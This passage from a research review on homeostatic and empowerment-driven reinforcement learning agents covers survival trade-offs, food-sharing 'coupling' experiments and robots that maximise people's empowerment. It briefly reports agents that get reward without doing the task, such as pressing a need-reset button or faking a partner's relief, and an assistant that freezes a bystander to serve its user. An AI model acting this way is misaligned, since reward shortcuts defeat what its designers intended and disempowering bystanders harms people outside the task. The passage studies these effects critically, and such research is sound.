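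At $d = 0.8$ the two agents lived for a similar time and acted with similar randomness, but the occupancy agent crossed between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the other agent only 3.8 times. So acting randomly isn't the same as exploring, and the occupancy agent explored more for a given lifespan. But the agents that lived longest explored least. When energy is scarce, varied behavior leaves less of it for survival, and putting both aims in one formula doesn't remove that trade-off. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote stress that the occupancy agent has no precision setting to tune, although its discount factor also affects how much risk it takes, as the example with the fatal action shows.

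The empowerment agent behaved much like the active inference agent, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight moves away. The researchers judged that a ten-step horizon required too much computation, because the agent would have had to consider 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, action sequences in each state. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an agent with a longer horizon would do.

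*Active Inference* (2026) reports that an agent that minimises free energy gains empowerment as it explores, even though empowerment is not an explicit goal. The paper measures *subjective* empowerment, the control that the agent believes it has.

### Does more empowerment mean more integrity?

Christov-Moore and colleagues' claim holds in some cases. In the pole-balancing task, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that empowerment agents favoured the upright position, from which a small push leads to many different results. This position is also the furthest from failure. In other cases, the state that leads to the most different results is not the one furthest from failure.

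*Many options in a dangerous place.* Suppose an agent can live in a safe corridor, where it can only go forward, go back or stay, or on an open plain, where it can move in four directions but has a 10% chance of being eaten at each step whatever it does. Death wipes out the effect of its actions, so its empowerment on the plain is the number of bits it would have if it were safe, multiplied by its chance of still being alive:

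| Steps ahead | Corridor (bits) | Plain (bits) | Chance of being alive on the plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 3.50 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 2.72 | 0.35 |

An agent that looks up to five steps ahead does better on the plain, although it will probably die there within seven steps. If it looks six or more steps ahead, it does better in the corridor. The switch comes much later when the danger is smaller. With a 0.1% risk of death per step, the plain is still better for an agent that looks 300 steps ahead (12.9 bits against 9.2), although the agent has a 26% chance of dying there within those 300 steps.

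A sleeping animal controls almost nothing, but it can't stay healthy without sleep. A robot with a worn joint might face a similar trade-off at a repair dock. If it enters, it can't move for three steps but is then as good as new. If it walks past, it won't get another chance and will break down for good at the tenth step. With a horizon of one step, entering gives the robot 0 bits of control and walking past gives it 2.32. Walking past still gives more with a horizon of nine steps (7.5 bits to 6.4). Entering gives more only when the horizon reaches ten steps (6.8 bits to 0).

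Someone with a serious illness has enough savings for any one of 16 purchases, or 4 bits of choice. Treatment would cure the illness but leave a choice of only 2 purchases, or 1 bit. Without treatment, the chance of dying is 50% each year. Over one year, keeping the money gives an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 bits, twice as much as treatment, but half the chance of survival. Over two years, both options give 1 bit, and over longer periods treatment gives more.

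A longer horizon corrects all three cases. As the horizon grows, the logarithm of the number of reachable states rises slowly, while the chance of surviving a constant danger shrinks exponentially, so survival eventually outweighs the number of reachable states. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that short-term and long-term empowerment lead to different actions, and they propose maximising empowerment over several timescales at once. But different timescales can favour different actions, as they do at the repair dock, and the proposal doesn't specify which timescale should take priority.

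The horizon also has to extend past the danger, and the agent's model has to include the danger. The robot at the dock needs a model that predicts its joint will fail at the tenth step, and the agent on the plain needs one that includes the predator. Empowerment was meant to help with unforeseen dangers, and it does help with some, because spare energy, working limbs and open exits are useful in many emergencies. If the model leaves out a danger, the agent has only these general resources to protect it, and it may lose them by walking into the danger.

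High integrity doesn't require much empowerment either. A patient in intensive care may be unable to move and still have an excellent chance of recovery, because other people control the drip and the ventilator. Without this care the patient would drift towards death, so the case meets the conditions of embodiment.

An agent can act only on the empowerment it believes it has. *Active Inference* distinguishes this from *objective* empowerment, which depends on how the world actually works. A robot that mistakes thin ice for solid ground will calculate that its empowerment is high in the middle of a frozen lake, because it believes it can move in any direction.

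## What agents with homeostatic drives have learned to do

Yoshida's first survival agent could only move or eat in a world of nine squares, whereas a real animal has to coordinate its muscles to reach food. Since 2021, researchers have given homeostatic rewards to simulated bodies that start out unable to walk, and to agents with several competing needs. The drive may explain why such an agent stays alive, but so may its training or the design of its body.

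### Learning to walk in order to eat

Yoshida et al. compared homeostatic rewards in agents with continuous motor control, which set the strength of each movement instead of picking from a short list of actions. Rewarding the fall in drive worked best, perhaps because it gives the agent immediate feedback and rarely makes dying more rewarding than surviving. The reward has no term for walking. Yoshida et al. describe the complexity as "outsourced" to the body and its surroundings, because the agent has to find some way to reach food across the room.

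An extension published in *Neural Networks* in 2024 added images to the agents' sensory inputs. According to the review by Yoshida and colleagues, the agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of controlling their internal state.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged animal in a physics simulator. A neural network set the torque of the animal's eight joint motors every 0.05 seconds. The network received the animal's posture, the distance to nearby food in each direction, and the levels of two invented nutrients, red and blue. A walled arena held ten red and ten blue balls of food.

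Both nutrients had a set point of 0 and fell by 0.00015 per step, and a ball raised the matching nutrient by 0.1. The animal died if either nutrient went below −1 or above 1. If it started at its set points and never ate, it would starve after 6,667 steps, or about five and a half minutes. The reward was

$$r_t = 100\,(d_t - d_{t+1}) - C_t, \qquad d = s_{\text{red}}^2 + s_{\text{blue}}^2$$

where $s$ is the level of a nutrient and $C_t$ is a small penalty for tilting the torso and for using torque. Eating a ball at a deficit of 0.5 gives a reward of about 9. The researchers added the penalty to make training easier, so the animal's gait doesn't come from homeostasis alone.

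Training took up to 150 million steps, or 87 days of simulated time, with ten copies of the animal gathering experience in parallel. When a copy died, the simulator restarted it with fresh nutrients and the shared policy kept what it had learned, so no single animal had to learn to walk before it starved. Each life was limited to 60,000 steps, so 150 million steps amount to at least 2,500 lives.

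### When no food has the right mix

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues wanted to know whether these agents eat like real animals over long periods. Nutritional biologists study how real animals eat by giving them only one kind of food, with the wrong balance of two nutrients. The animal must then eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or some of both. Species differ in how they compromise, and biologists distinguish three typical patterns.

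To illustrate, suppose an animal needs 1.2 units of each nutrient, which is what the simulated body uses in 8,000 steps. Each ball now contains 0.075 units of blue and 0.025 of red:

| Pattern | Balls eaten | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction: meets the need for blue and ignores red | 16 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Closest distance: gets as near as possible to both targets | About 19 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
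| Equal distance: excess of blue equals shortage of red | 24 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The researchers produced all three patterns with the same reward by changing the animal's metabolism. The closest-distance pattern appeared when the two nutrients ran down independently. The no-interaction pattern appeared when red stayed at its set point whatever the animal ate. The equal-distance pattern appeared when the body converted any excess of one nutrient into the one it lacked. In the example, 24 balls leave the animal with 0.6 too much blue and 0.6 too little red, and converting the extra blue into red corrects both.

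After training, the researchers froze each policy and tested it for 8,000 steps on various food mixtures. The agents' total intake followed the three expected curves, which biologists have observed in locusts. The drive and the learning algorithm led the agents to the food, but the differences between the curves came from the metabolism the researchers had programmed.

A change in the drive can produce similar behaviour. The researchers kept the closest-distance metabolism and gave the two nutrients different weights:

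$$d = \frac{2w_{\text{red}}}{w_{\text{blue}}+w_{\text{red}}}\, s_{\text{red}}^2 + \frac{2w_{\text{blue}}}{w_{\text{blue}}+w_{\text{red}}}\, s_{\text{blue}}^2$$

As the weight of blue increased from 1 to 16 times that of red, the animals' eating moved towards the no-interaction pattern. An observer who knew only what an animal ate therefore couldn't tell whether it had no need for red or just a weak drive for it. An animal with a weak drive for red can still die from a shortage of it.

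The published averages partly hide such deaths because they include only animals that survived all 8,000 steps. The weighting experiment also left out any mixture that ten or fewer of 20 animals survived. The curves therefore show how survivors ate, not how well the drive kept animals alive.

During training, blue balls had always relieved a shortage of blue. In the test, balls of both colours had the same contents, which in some conditions were mostly red nutrient. Closest-distance animals that were short of blue kept going to blue balls even as they took in far too much red. Their internal sensors registered the imbalance, but their policy was frozen, so they couldn't learn from it.

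### One reward or one learner per need

Combining several needs in one reward requires deciding in advance how much each need counts, although this may be unknown or may change. It can also slow learning, because the best action may differ between internal states, and an agent with four needs, each at one of ten levels, has 10,000 such states. An agent that has found food also needs some reason to look for water.

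In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared a single network with a modular agent that has one learner for each need. Both agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner of a square ten steps wide. Each agent saw the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step.

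The single network got the usual reward, the fall in a drive computed from all four needs. The modular agent had four networks, each rewarded only for its own need. At each step, every network gave a value to each of the four possible moves. The agent added up the values for each move and usually made the move with the highest total. The two designs had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million. The researchers used the discount factor that worked best for the single network, to avoid putting it at a disadvantage.

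The single-network agent did better the longer it moved at random at the start of training. The modular agent matched the best single-network agents with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that actions driven by one module provide exploration for the others. When hunger dominates, the agent walks to the food, and the thirst network learns about places it would not have led the agent to.

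Halfway through each run, the researchers fixed the fourth need at 20, far above anything the agent had experienced. The modular agent kept regulating the other three needs, but the single network's regulation was badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

The drive formula probably accounts for part of this difference. With the exponents they used, correcting a deviation of 1 in one need normally gives a reward of 1. With another need stuck 15 units from its set point, the reward for the same correction is only

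$$\sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.002$$

The single network had therefore lost nearly all its incentive to meet the other three needs, while the modular agent's separate rewards for those needs were unchanged. A drive that added up the squared deviations would have preserved the incentive, so testing a single network with that drive would show how much the modules contribute. They probably contribute something, because all four networks in the modular agent also received the unusual reading of 20 as an input and still worked.

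Adding up values can also produce bad compromises. Suppose food lies to the north and water to the south. The hunger network assigns 5 to a step north and 0 to a step south, and the thirst network does the reverse, so each step totals 5. If both networks assign 3 to a step east, the agent goes east because that step totals 6, even though it leads to neither food nor water. Dulberg and colleagues call their method a simple heuristic and suggest that another learner could set the weight of each need.

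Their follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in various environments. It also reports that modular agents performed well as the number of conflicting needs grew.

Other designs keep one decision-maker but let the internal state change how it works. In Millidge, Song and colleagues' *Reward Bases*, the agent learns a separate value for each type of reward and combines the values according to its current physiological state. For example, an agent that has learned that a path leads to water can value the path more as soon as the agent becomes thirsty, without relearning.

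In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) added an attention mechanism to help the agent learn behaviour suited to its internal state. An attention mechanism is a part of a network that determines how much weight different information receives. KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, lists a related conference paper by the same researchers on "soft behavior switching". A soft switch can blend two behaviours instead of stopping the first before starting the second, as a hard switch does.

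### Learning where the food has gone

The four-legged animals couldn't adjust when the contents of the food changed because their policies were frozen. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* discusses combining homeostasis with *meta-reinforcement learning*, or learning how to learn, as a possible remedy. A network with an internal memory trains in a world that keeps changing and learns to use that memory to adapt. After training, it can respond to new changes even though its parameters stay fixed.

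*Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025) tested this with a *bandit* task, named after the slot machine. An agent could pull one of three arms or rest. One arm gave food 90% of the time, and the others gave none. At each step, the food had a 1% chance of moving. The agent used 0.05 units of energy per step and gained 0.12 from a meal. It died if its energy strayed more than 1 unit from the set point.

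The agent has to find out where the food is, because pulling arms at random gains it only 0.036 units per step on average and it uses 0.05, so it starves. If it keeps pulling the arm with the food, it eventually dies of overeating. To stay at its set point, it must eat on about 42% of steps and notice when the food has moved, which happens about 20 times in a full life of 2,000 steps.

All the agents had the same body and the same task, but they received different information:

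| What the network received | Result |
|---|---|
| Energy level only | Did not survive for long |
| Energy level and last action | Survived much longer |
| Last four energy levels and last action | Did better still |
| Energy level, last action and last reward | Learned most efficiently |

An agent that observed only its energy level had no record of which arm it had just pulled, so it couldn't connect a rise in energy with that arm. It survived only when the food happened to stay in one place. Adding the last action to its observations solved this. Including several consecutive energy readings also helped, because the reward depends on how energy changes from one step to the next.

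The experiment supports the claim that an agent can learn how to learn from a reward based on its own body. But the agent that failed had the same drive as those that succeeded, so the difference came from information about the agent's own actions. The task is also very small, with one need and four actions, and Yoshida reset both agent and environment after each death.

### A network whose learning rate is at stake

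In all these experiments, the body can fail while the network that controls it stays undamaged. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to make the network itself vulnerable in *Need is All You Need*. Their network sorts images of handwritten digits, and the digits it "eats" change its *learning rate*, the size of the adjustment it makes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lower the rate, and those from 5 to 9 raise it.

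About every 100 images, the network can accept or reject the digit it is shown. Suppose its learning rate is 0.005 and it classifies the digit as a 7, which would raise the rate to 0.0055. The program trains one simulated copy of the network on the last 100 images at the old rate and another at the new rate. If the copy with the new rate classifies those images more accurately, the network accepts the digit and its learning rate rises to 0.0055.

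To make the world unstable, the researchers repeatedly picked two digits and swapped their labels, so that every image of a 0 might now count as a 9. They compared the network with one whose learning rate never changed and one whose rate wandered at random, running each 20 times:

| Label swaps per pass through the data | Result for the vulnerable network |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly less accurate than the network with a constant rate |
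| Up to about 10 | Still only marginally less accurate |
| 500, or one every 100 images | Kept improving, while the constant-rate network fell to near chance |
| Alternating calm and stormy periods | Best average accuracy, but sometimes worse in calm periods |

The network was weak in calm periods because it raised its learning rate during a storm and was slow to lower it afterwards. The overall pattern was similar with a second set of images, which showed items of clothing.

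Vulnerability therefore did slight harm in a stable world and helped greatly in a very unstable one. But it is doubtful that vulnerability produced the benefit. Man and colleagues write that a network that misidentifies an object can mispredict the object's effect on itself. In their published pseudocode, however, the effect depends on the label the network predicts, not the true label. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, its learning rate rises, as it predicted. The network can also reject any digit, and it accepts only those that pass a test on recent data. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, a wrong classification could never expose the network to an unexpected harmful effect. It would only determine whether the network tried a higher or a lower learning rate on that occasion.

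The method amounts to an automatic search for a good learning rate, which a program could do without any reference to eating by testing slightly higher and lower rates on recent images. Changing the rate isn't enough by itself, since the network whose rate wandered varied widely in accuracy. The researchers didn't compare their method with Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the size of its adjustments, because they doubted that such algorithms suit a world where old data quickly become misleading. A constant but higher rate would also be a useful comparison, since the vulnerable network raised its own rate when the labels changed often. If the network regulates its rate every 100 images, the simulated copies roughly triple the training computation.

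The network has no terminal state either. A bad learning rate makes it classify poorly, but it can keep classifying and recover later.

### How much of the benefit comes from the drive?

Metoyer used the key-and-door task described earlier to separate the effect of the drive from that of the training more carefully. Agents with three needs added to the task reward learned the task in 20 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents with the task reward alone. Agents that could satisfy their needs directly, using the button that resets them, did worse than agents with no needs, succeeding in only 1 of 20 runs.

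Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved the task after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. Metoyer had expected growing needs to speed up learning by making the agent hurry. The agents benefited from being rewarded for picking up the key and opening the door, two subgoals that Metoyer had written into the needs. Ordinary bonuses for those subgoals might have worked as well.

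The need to see new views, which contains no such hint, helped less than a standard novelty bonus. With that need alone, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster. With the novelty bonus, they solved it in 17.

When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, because each pickup relieved their need to pick things up. When needs grew by 1/160 per step, no agents did this. The habit didn't help the agents overall, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum.

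The habit also depended on *advantage normalization*, a setting that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience to a standard size. When needs grew by 1/40 per step, 27 of 60 agents developed the habit with this setting on, and none of 60 did with it off. In a second task, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all later stopped. The same drive can therefore look like a compulsion or a helpful hint, depending on how the learning program processes it.

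### One life or many

The nutrition animals and the bandit agent could die, but after each death the same policy continued in a new body. Dulberg and colleagues' grid agents each learned in a single run of 30,000 steps without a reset, but nothing happened if their resources ran out. An agent that could die and had only one life would have to learn under much harsher conditions than any of these agents.

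*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review of agents that keep learning, describes a similar gap. None of the studies it covers tests a single agent that learns without resets and, throughout its life, revises its goals, its attitude to risk and the weight it gives to the future. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that agents motivated only by the state of their bodies can keep learning new skills, one of the abilities such an agent would need.

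Researchers are also building more demanding environments. *EVAAA* (Lee et al., 2025) introduced a three-dimensional one where an agent must regulate food, water, body temperature and tissue damage, with a reward based on these variables. Training gets harder in stages, and separate environments test whether the agent can cope with conditions it has never met. There are predators and a day-night cycle, and in one test the agent must decide whether a resource is worth the risk of injury.

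In August 2026, Sungwoo Lee and colleagues published a broader framework called *interoceptive AI* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They propose that an agent use its internal state both to calculate reward and as context for everything it learns. For example, hunger could change how fast the agent learns or how much it explores. According to AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a robot with a damaged part might learn to put less stress on it and avoid routes where it had collided with something. The application to robots is still a proposal, and the team plans to study how damage affects an agent's attention and planning.

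Agents can also regulate themselves without reinforcement learning. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) calculated the best policies directly in simple worlds and used simulated evolution in larger ones. Its agents had several decaying needs and learned to plan ahead when resources were sparse. The agent in *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* relies on a model of the activity of groups of neurons, and keeps its temperature stable by moving to suitable places, as desert lizards do.

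Homeostatic reinforcement learning has also been used on physical robots. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2024 robot study by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi as evidence that the method can work in real-world systems. A physical robot can't die thousands of times, as the simulated animals did, unless someone repairs it each time.

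## Whether care for others follows from self-maintenance

Christov-Moore and colleagues hold that care for others can develop from an agent's drives concerning its own body and options, without being imposed as a separate goal. The strongest form of their argument concerns an agent that has to last for a long time. It can't meet every future need alone, so it depends on others who pool resources and information with it. It learns where its own body ends by learning which parts of the world respond reliably to its actions. If other agents coordinate with it reliably, the boundary between itself and them starts to become less distinct, and protecting their ability to act also protects its own.

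This argument conflates different reasons for protecting others. An agent might protect them because they are useful to it, because it counts them as part of itself, or because it cares about them for their own sake.

Of the reasons an agent might have to care for others, their usefulness is the one that a longer planning horizon strengthens most. In the earlier example of a body that can be healthy, damaged or dead, suppose a partner carries out the repairs. Having this partner doesn't change a healthy agent's probability of surviving the next two steps, but it raises the probability of surviving three steps by 0.01 and ten steps by 0.21. A far-sighted agent therefore has a reason to keep its partner alive that a short-sighted one lacks. That reason disappears if someone installs a machine that does the repairs equally well.

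Reliable coordination is a doubtful test of what is part of the self. A remote-controlled forklift would pass it more easily than a colleague who sometimes refuses requests, and a newborn baby would fail it. Being part of the self doesn't guarantee protection either, since a lizard sheds its tail to escape a predator.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest that care extends an agent's striving beyond its own death, because those it has helped live on. But a dead agent receives no reward and has no empowerment (control over its future states). What happens to others after its death can't raise its return unless its drive already includes them.

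Caring about others usually means that they matter to an agent in themselves, so it will help a stranger who can never help it in return. Care of this kind doesn't follow from depending on others or from having a wider sense of self. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe care as "a general strategy for preserving structure", which is closer to valuing others for their usefulness.

### Sharing food

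Capuchin monkeys will sometimes pass food through a mesh to a monkey that has none. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, simulated this situation to find out when agents that regulate their own bodies will help each other. They published a longer version as *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

In the simplest task, one agent, the Possessor, has unlimited food. The other, the Partner, has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy turns low with probability 0.1 per step. At every step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes food, which makes the Partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

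The Possessor's reward is the fall in its drive, the number that measures its need. In some conditions, Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to it:

$$D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}$$

This is *homeostatic coupling*, which means including another agent's need in one's own drive. Yoshida and Man call it affective empathy, and they call observing the other's need cognitive empathy. They trained 20 agents in each of four conditions:

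| Condition | Observes the Partner's energy | Coupled to the Partner's need | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, and more than the Partner needed |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low |

Only the coupled agents kept both bodies functioning for long. Observation made the coupled agents' help more accurate, but had no such effect on uncoupled agents.

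In the second task, the Partner is stuck at the left end of a row of five squares and the food is at the right end, so the Possessor has to fetch food, carry it across and hand it over. Both agents lose 0.003 units of energy per step and gain 0.1 from a meal, and the episode ends if either strays more than 1 unit from the set point of 0. A meal replaces the energy lost over about 33 steps and a delivery takes about 10, so the Possessor has plenty of time to feed itself and the Partner.

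Drive in this task is the squared deviation, and the researchers multiplied rewards by 100. If the Possessor is 0.1 units short of energy and the Partner is 0.5 short, eating gives the coupled Possessor a reward of 1 and passing the food gives it 4.5. If both are 0.5 short, eating gives 9 and passing still gives 4.5, so the Possessor gets more reward by eating first. Without coupling, the Possessor never gets a reward for passing food. The results matched those of the first task.

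In the third task, both agents move around an open field and can find, eat and share food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move and will starve unless the other brings it food. Accidents can also immobilize an agent without warning. Here too, agents learned to help only when coupling was present. In one recorded sequence, an agent collected food and brought it to its immobile partner, which then started moving again.

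### Inferring need from expression

In these tasks, the coupled agents received the Partner's energy level, either directly or through their reward. Animals have to work this out from faces, postures and sounds. In their 2025 experiments, Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from the agent's internal state. Both agents had the same network, just as members of one species might show hunger in the same way.

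The Possessor could observe both its own expression and its own energy, so it trained a second network, the *self-decoder*, to estimate its energy from its expression, reducing the mean squared error. It then applied the self-decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy. In the coupled conditions, the Partner's estimated need replaced the true one in the Possessor's drive.

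The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the row of five squares. Where there are two figures, the Possessor received the Partner's expression either as it was or after decoding:

| Condition | Trained self-decoder | Untrained self-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356 or 342 | 368 or 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 or 2,812 | 1,125 or 1,182 |

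A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the Partner in the cognitive condition probably starved in about that time. Training the self-decoder clearly helped in the full condition, but in the affective condition the confidence intervals overlap widely (2,147 ± 558 against 1,628 ± 795).

Yoshida and Man had not expected an untrained self-decoder to help, and it had not helped in the first food-sharing task. They suggest that it may have helped in this one because energy varies continuously instead of being just high or low. An untrained network still produces a number that changes with the Partner's energy, so reducing this measure of "need" may sometimes require feeding the Partner.

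The method depends on the two bodies being alike. Christov-Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent could reuse the model of its own body to understand others, and expect shared vulnerability to help robots understand people. But a robot that slows down only when its battery is low might take a person's slow walk as a sign of hunger. Being mortal wouldn't correct this mistake, because two mortal bodies can express need in different ways.

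### What the coupling experiments support

The experiments show that coupling is enough to produce help in these settings. They also suggest that a shared predicament is not enough. In the open field, both agents had the same kind of body, faced the same dangers and could observe the other's need, but this did not lead them to help.

The designers built in the coupling between the Partner's hunger and the Possessor's reward, and they chose its sign. If the weight were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the same vulnerable Possessor would be rewarded when its Partner went hungry, and a good self-decoder would make it better at causing hunger. Such a coupling might instead evolve. In some of Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, prey evolved a strong attraction to other prey, but attraction to a group that offers protection is very different from feeding a hungry member of it.

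In the 2024 paper, Yoshida and Man draw the stronger conclusion that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis. This conclusion depends on the reward. In the first task, the episode ended for both agents if the Partner's energy stayed low. This gives the Possessor no selfish reason to share if the end of an episode has a value of zero, as it usually does, because a Possessor that eats at every step already keeps its drive at the minimum and has no further reward to gain.

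The Possessor could instead have received a reward of 1 for every step the episode lasted. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, its return would then have been less than 20 if it never shared and almost 100 if it kept both agents alive. That difference would have given it a strong reason to feed the Partner without any coupling, much as a robot has reason to keep its charger working.

The open field comes closer to testing real dependence, because a stranded agent needs the other's help, but it hardly tests the argument from long horizons. The chance of an accident is 0.0005 per step, so at a discount factor of 0.99 an agent's discounted probability of ever having one is only about 5%. At 0.9999 it would be about 83%. The simulator also causes accidents only while both agents can move, so an agent that leaves its partner stranded is safe from accidents itself. Agents that look much further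 ahead, in a world where they often need rescue, might learn to help each other without coupling, though they would do so because others are useful.

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) repeated the comparison with a much simpler agent that plans by a fixed formula and doesn't learn. The partner's death doesn't end the actor's episode, so the actor has no incentive to keep its partner alive just to prolong the episode. In a one-step task, the actor passed its food to its partner instead of eating it once the coupling weight exceeded about 0.91. Passing left the actor with 0.54 energy and its partner with 0.44, compared with 0.79 and 0.19 when the actor ate.

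In a longer task, the coupled actor carried food along a corridor to its partner. It stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or gave it a false reading of the partner's energy. Sanyal points out that observing the partner could not have mattered without the coupling, because the formula let the partner's state influence the actor's choices only through the coupling. The experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism more than it tests a hypothesis.

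Coupling also didn't guarantee a rescue. The actor helped at every weight from 0.25 to 1 when the agents used little energy, but at none of the weights Sanyal tried when they used more.

It is hard to say whether a coupled agent treats the other agent as part of itself or as someone else who matters. In Yoshida and Man's formula, the reward is the relief of the Possessor's need plus half the relief of the Partner's. One can describe this as a self that includes the Partner or as a bonus for the Partner's welfare, but the agent behaves the same way under either description.

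An agent might also lower the coupled drive without helping the Partner. An agent that relies on the self-decoder responds to the Partner's expression, so it would get the same reward if it could change that expression without feeding the Partner. If coupling worked only at close range, the agent could lower the drive by walking away. Metoyer's agents, which could press a button to reset their needs, show that such a shortcut can readily disrupt learning.

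### An agent and its pet

The maximum occupancy principle, which has an agent seek as much variety as possible in its future actions and states, can include others in a different way. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent that shares an arena with a pet. The agent can go anywhere, and a lever in one corner opens and closes a fence that blocks only the pet. The pet moves at random, and the agent always knows where it is.

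When only the variety of the agent's own actions counted (β = 0), the fence was open about half the time. For the agent, moving the lever was just one more action, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it had started. When the unpredictability of the next state counted equally (β = 1), the agent left the fence open almost all the time. This let the pet roam, but the agent gave up some variety in its own actions because it seldom closed the fence. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this behaviour more "altruistic".

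Including the pet's position in the objective has much the same role as coupling. The agent's own moves have predictable results, so all the unpredictability comes from the pet. In the open, the pet has nine possible moves, including staying put, which give an entropy of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Against a wall or a closed fence, it has six, which give an entropy of 1.8. With β = 0, the agent still observes the pet's position, like Yoshida and Man's agents in the cognitive condition, but it has no incentive to open the fence.

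Unlike coupling, which responds to the other's need, this objective responds to movement that the agent can't predict. A ball bouncing at random would serve the agent as well as the pet does, and a pet that wanted to sleep in one place would contribute nothing. The simulated pet has no needs and can't die, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would protect it.

### When one agent's control is another's loss

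Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that empowerment can be zero-sum. An agent that forces another to serve it may gain control while the other loses it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give a more general reason. Control over anything two agents share is limited, so if one controls it fully, the other has no control over it. If two robots share a two-position switch, for example, the one that always sets it last has one bit of control over it and the other has none.

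Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an embodied agent's social behaviour to depend heavily on its environment and on the bodies of the agents around it. They leave open whether seeking empowerment over several timescales would lead an agent to care for others. One reason it might is that an agent taking control away from others now may lose the help it needs later.

That reasoning works when others give help that they could withhold and that the agent can't get elsewhere. It fails when the agent can replace them or force them to help. A dairy farmer who plans decades ahead has good reason to keep the cows healthy but not to take down the fence, because cows can produce milk with very few options. Planning further ahead can even favour control, because a partner with many options may one day use them against the agent.

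Salge and Polani report an example of this caution from a computer game in which a computer-controlled companion sought to preserve its own empowerment. The human player could kill the companion with arrows. The companion assumed that the player was equally likely to take any action, so it kept out of the line of fire and tended to avoid the player. It became less inclined to flee when the researchers changed its model to assume that the player would not kill it. Salge and Polani conclude that an agent seeking only its own empowerment has no built-in reason to approach or avoid people, and will probably drift away if they offer it nothing.

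### Robots that maximise people's empowerment

Salge and Polani therefore propose putting people's empowerment into the robot's objective directly. They take Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must protect people, obey them and preserve itself, and replace each with a quantity that the robot tries to keep high:

| Asimov's law | Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people | Human empowerment | A person's control over what that person will later perceive |
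| Obey people | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | A person's control over what the robot will later perceive |
| Preserve itself | Robot empowerment | The robot's control over what it will later perceive |

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but can't harm the robot. If the person is near enough to walk past the laser, their empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it. Their empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them and gets in the way. So the robot has a reason to block the beam and to stay out of the person's way, even though it has no instructions about lasers.

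Transfer empowerment keeps the robot where the person can influence it and favours consistent responses to people. Salge and Polani prefer this direction of influence to the reverse, which would give the robot an incentive to take control away from the person.

They also conjecture that a robot with a long enough horizon would need only the first quantity, because it must keep working to keep helping. This reverses the argument from embodiment, in which Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Polani, start with a self-preserving agent and hope that care will follow. Here the designer supplies the concern for people, and self-preservation would follow from it.

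Having more options doesn't always make a person better off. For example, someone who asks a robot to lock away their cigarettes wants fewer options. How far ahead the robot looks also matters. Salge and Polani acknowledge that a robot that looks a few seconds ahead might stop a person from falling into a pit, but would treat an environmental law as only a loss of freedom. The robot also needs a model of what the person can perceive and do.

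A further problem is who counts. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that serves one user while a bystander pursues goals of their own on the same grid of 25 squares. The assistant can move boxes that block people's paths. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each type of assistant and counted those in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

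| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal and pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

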